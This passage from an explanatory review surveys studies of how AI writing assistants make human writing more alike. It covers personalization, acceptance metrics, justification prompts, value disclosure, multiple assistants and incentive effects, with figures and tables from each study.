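The statistical test should shuffle writers between groups, because pairs of texts are not independent. Another group could use the acceptance-trained copy with its suggestions matched in length to the other copy's, which would separate the effect of wording from that of length. Recruiting writers from several countries would show whose style the texts moved toward, and a final task without the assistant would show whether the effect lasted.

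### A stricter definition of acceptance

*MindCopilot* also proposes a way to estimate acceptance without live users. A language model compares each suggestion with what the author wrote next. It checks first for obvious faults, such as repeating the previous words, then for format and style, and finally for meaning and intent. If an author wrote "Some studies suggest that" a method works, a suggestion that states the claim as fact should fail, even though it is on the right subject.

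Matching what the author wrote is a better target than clicks in one respect, because a bland sentence that any writer would tolerate can still fail if this author wrote something else.

However, the measure agrees only weakly with people. On about 1,200 examples, its decisions matched those of experts 69% to 82% of the time, depending on which model did the judging, but most of that agreement could be chance. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the match was 81% and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.15. Chance alone would therefore have produced a match of about 78%, as can happen when nearly all the decisions are the same.

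The researchers then used the measure as the only reward for training a small model, and the share of its suggestions that passed rose from 1.5% to 8.3%. Another version, which was also given the writer's responses to earlier suggestions, reached 9.7% when tested with that history. Developers can therefore train on this measure, but doing so would not necessarily preserve differences between writers. A model that can't tell writers apart would still pass most often by suggesting the majority's version. The measure also scores each document separately, so giving thousands of writers the same sentence would not lower the score.

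### Varied and personalized suggestions

Developers can ask a model for variety directly. *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that proposed typicality bias, does this with a prompt that requests several answers and a probability for each. But random variety doesn't preserve the differences between writers. If an assistant gave each user a random style, their texts would differ from one another but wouldn't sound like the people who wrote them.

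Personalization is meant to make suggestions vary with the writer. Smart Compose did this with a small model built from each user's past emails. *FAVoR* (2026) describes a newer method for federated training, in which many people's devices improve a shared model without pooling their texts. Each author's copy of the model keeps a component for that author's style. On blog and Reddit texts, the method preserved more of each author's style than standard alternatives did, and the continuations remained useful. The study's style measure was designed to separate an author's writing habits from their favorite topics.

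In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested a simpler form of personalization with 176 people. Each person wrote an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter, in varying order, with one-sentence suggestions from an AI assistant. For half of them, the assistant based its suggestions on a short sample of their writing. People rated their ownership of the assisted texts 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale than their ownership of the email, though the type of text may explain part of the difference. Personalization raised ownership of the assisted texts by about 0.43 points and the share of text that came from the AI by five percentage points. A company would therefore have a commercial reason to personalize, but people who feel that a text is theirs may still be writing more like everyone else.

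Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out when personalization would keep writers apart. In their mathematical model, each writer has a preferred style *r* but gives some weight λ to the assistant's style *q*, and eventually settles at

$$p = (1-\lambda)r + \lambda q.$$

Suppose Ana prefers contractions 80% of the time and Ben 20%, and both give the assistant a weight of one half. The researchers' equations then give these long-run results.

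| Assistant | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Shared, always uses 30% | 55% | 25% | 30 |
| Shared, retrained on both writers | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Personal, half from own text and half from everyone's | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Personal, own text only | 80% | 20% | **60** |

Retraining the shared assistant moves both writers toward a different norm but brings them no closer together than before. Personalization fully preserves the difference between the writers only if each assistant learns only from its own user. Each assistant then has less data to learn from, and a new user's assistant has almost none.

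Personalization could also keep a writer's habits from changing. If Ben comes to prefer contractions 60% of the time but his assistant still imitates his old emails, then by the same equation he would use them only 40% of the time. Retraining on his new emails would let him reach 60% eventually, provided he keeps aiming for it. A writer without a firm preference may accept the old style, and the assistant will then learn it again from the new text. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model of someone's style may be too constraining, but no published experiment seems to have followed writers long enough to measure this. The risk is greatest for students, since their early essays are a poor guide to how they should write later.

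### Asking writers to justify a decision

Designers can also make acceptance less automatic without changing the model. In *Think Before You Accept*, students wrote a research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for revising it. Four were sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with false references. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion and 64 to also write a reason for each decision.

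Having to give reasons cut acceptance of the flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of the sound ones didn't change significantly (81% without reasons, 86% with them). Making students decide on each suggestion separately, which took more clicks, didn't have this effect. About 31% of these students accepted all eight suggestions, nearly the same as the 32% in another group who could accept everything at once.

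When students gave reasons, the median time for decisions rose from about two minutes to five among those who did not accept everything. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of giving a reason from that of spending longer on the decision. Many reasons were shallow, such as "it's reasonable," and most students who rejected the invented theory didn't mention that it was false.

The students became better at rejecting bad advice, but suggestions that make writing blander are often easy to justify, such as replacing an odd but vivid phrase with a clear, common one. The researchers did not measure how similar the proposals became. The students' acceptance of sound suggestions did not change, which gives little reason to expect more variety.

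### Disclosing an assistant's values

Gao and colleagues tested whether people would rely less on an assistant if they knew it had its own values. They gave GPT-4o 15 survey questions on subjects such as trust and religion, and presented its answers in a chart as the assistant's values. They divided the 149 participants into four groups, which the table compares.

| Before writing, participants | Acceptance rate | Similarity between essays |
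|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey themselves | 8.7% | 0.53 |
| Saw the AI's values | 7.7% | **0.46** |
| Answered the survey, then saw the AI's values | 6.5% | 0.58 |
| Answered the survey, then saw both sets of answers | 6.5% | 0.60 |

People who saw only the AI's values took 24% of their text from the assistant, compared with 36% for those who saw no values. Their essays were also less alike and contained more personal stories. The acceptance rate did not fall significantly in any group, so the change would have been hard to detect from a log of acceptances.

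Lexical diversity, measured with the type-token ratio, did not rise significantly either. This ratio reflects variety within each essay, so the result is consistent with the lower similarity between essays.

The chart may not explain the more distinctive essays, because the group that wrote them answered the survey after writing, while the group that saw no values answered it before. A fairer comparison is between the two groups that answered the survey first and differed only in whether they then saw the AI's values. Of these, the group that saw the chart wrote essays that were more alike. Answering questions about their own values may have affected what people wrote, or the groups may have differed by chance. Disclosure is easy to add and might reduce reliance on the AI, but this experiment is weak evidence that it keeps writers distinct.

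### One assistant or two

When everyone uses the same assistant, adding a second one with a different role might widen the range of ideas. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) compared 247 people who wrote two short essays alone, with one general assistant, or with two specialized ones. For an argument, one specialized assistant raised objections and the other checked logic and evidence. For a story, one focused on imagination and the other on structure. The assistants commented on the writing in messages of up to 50 words.

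| | Alone | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of ideas | 0.735 | **0.748** | 0.737 |
| Gain in quality on a five-point scale | – | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Ideas were significantly more alike when people wrote with one assistant than with none, and with two assistants they were almost the same as when people wrote alone. But the difference between one assistant and two was just short of significant (*p* = 0.065), so the advantage of using two is promising but not established. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants. One said that getting suggestions from both made them "less focused and less sure about my direction."

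The pair was ChatGPT and Claude, while people in the single-assistant group had one or the other. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of specialized roles from the effect of consulting two models. Testing two general assistants, or one model in both roles, would help show which matters.

### Where the person's work enters

Which part of the writing a person does also matters. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) reports that articles on the same topic were less varied when ChatGPT did most of the writing than when people wrote alone. Argumentative essays written mostly by ChatGPT were also less varied than those written mostly by a person with ChatGPT's help.

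In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided the writing process more finely, into six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories, people did one kind of task and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. The table shows how much the final stories for the same prompt differed in meaning, where 0 means identical.

| What people did | Difference between final stories | What AI did afterwards |
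|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 0.21 | Revised after each review |
| Wrote the draft | 0.28 | Reviewed and revised twice |
| Planned | 0.36 | Wrote, reviewed and revised |
| Revised | **0.40** | Nothing after the last revision |

Human review added almost nothing to the 0.19 average for stories written by AI alone, while stories written without AI averaged 0.53. The reviewers could ask for changes, but how their comments affected the text depended on the model. Workplaces that have people approve AI text may therefore not preserve those people's voices.

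People who revised the stories cut and transformed parts of the plot, while AI mostly rephrased or elaborated what was there. The stories revised by people had the lowest average creativity rating of the four arrangements, 4.54 out of 7, compared with 5.33 for human review, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Li and colleagues favor human planning, which kept ratings close to those of the all-AI stories and preserved most of the variety through the later stages.

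The comparison is slightly uneven because each chain had two human revisers but only one planner. Different people also did different stages, so the results show how much the stories differed from each other, not whether one person's style survived. A plan can preserve someone's ideas even when the model supplies all the wording.

### Editing a draft toward one's own style

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested whether people can restore their own style to an AI draft by editing it. The 81 participants worked on personal tasks such as wedding vows and apology letters. For some tasks, they listed the details they wanted and then edited an AI draft until it sounded like them, and for others they wrote alone. A model trained to recognize authors scored how similar the texts were in style.

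Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations closer to the participants' unassisted writing, and closer to their own style than to other people's. Some edits were small but personal, such as changing "assistance" to "help" or adopting British spelling. The finished texts were still much more similar to AI writing than to the participants' own, with a gap of 1.43 standard deviations. They were also more like one another than unassisted texts were, because the features of the AI's style that people left in were largely the same, even though they removed different ones.

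Participants rated the edited versions as more like themselves than the original drafts, in agreement with the measurements. But they also thought the edited texts represented their style as well as the ones they had written alone, while the measurements still showed a gap. Across texts, the correlation between their ratings and the measured similarity was only 0.24.

The program may have counted features that don't matter to writers. It also compared each person's edited vows or apology with texts they had written for other occasions, which could exaggerate the remaining gap. Even so, "Does this sound like you?" is a poor test of homogenization, because people can sincerely answer yes while their texts converge. The researchers did not ask the intended recipients, who might notice what the writers missed.

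### Speed, polish and a shared loss

Perhaps writers don't value distinctiveness as much as researchers do. After the editing experiment, 58 of the 81 participants said they would rather edit an AI draft than write alone in future, even when personal style mattered to them. Readers also benefit from clear, conventional emails. Preserving every difference would be a bad goal if people had to give up help they want.

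The main reply is the social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser found with stories, in which each writer's choice harms others in a way the writer never sees. Thejaswi and colleagues show when that harm outweighs the benefits of conforming. Suppose each of 100 writers gains 3 points of convenience by adopting a common style, but the lost variety takes 0.05 points from each of the other 99. Each writer is 3 points better off adopting the style, whatever the others do. But if everyone adopts it, each writer also loses 4.95 points because of the others and ends up 1.95 points worse off than if nobody had.

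The same arithmetic favors conformity if the loss to every other person is 0.02 points instead of 0.05, because everyone then ends up 1.02 points better off. Thejaswi and colleagues accept that some standardization is useful, and their model can't be used to determine which case applies to emails, essays or novels. Nobody appears to have measured how much readers and writers lose when other people's prose becomes more alike. That loss is probably small for meeting requests and much larger for fiction.

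Writers' choices also depend on what others reward. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports that people using AI produced more varied texts when the researchers rewarded originality instead of technical quality. They kept using the AI but adopted less of its wording. Their texts were somewhat lower in technical quality and still less varied than those of people writing alone. The gain in variety was statistically significant in only one of two studies. Edwards and Togelius (2026), in *Nonslop*, went further with a game that penalized players for using suggested words, but they had no comparison version that welcomed suggestions.

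An average preference for speed can also hide a conflict between users. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models people who must decide how much effort to spend explaining what they want. In the model, people with common tastes accept the default, while people with unusual tastes spend more effort or stop using the AI. Better personalization would reduce that effort. Until then, most users being satisfied is weak evidence that a default suits everyone, particularly if the people it suits least have already left.
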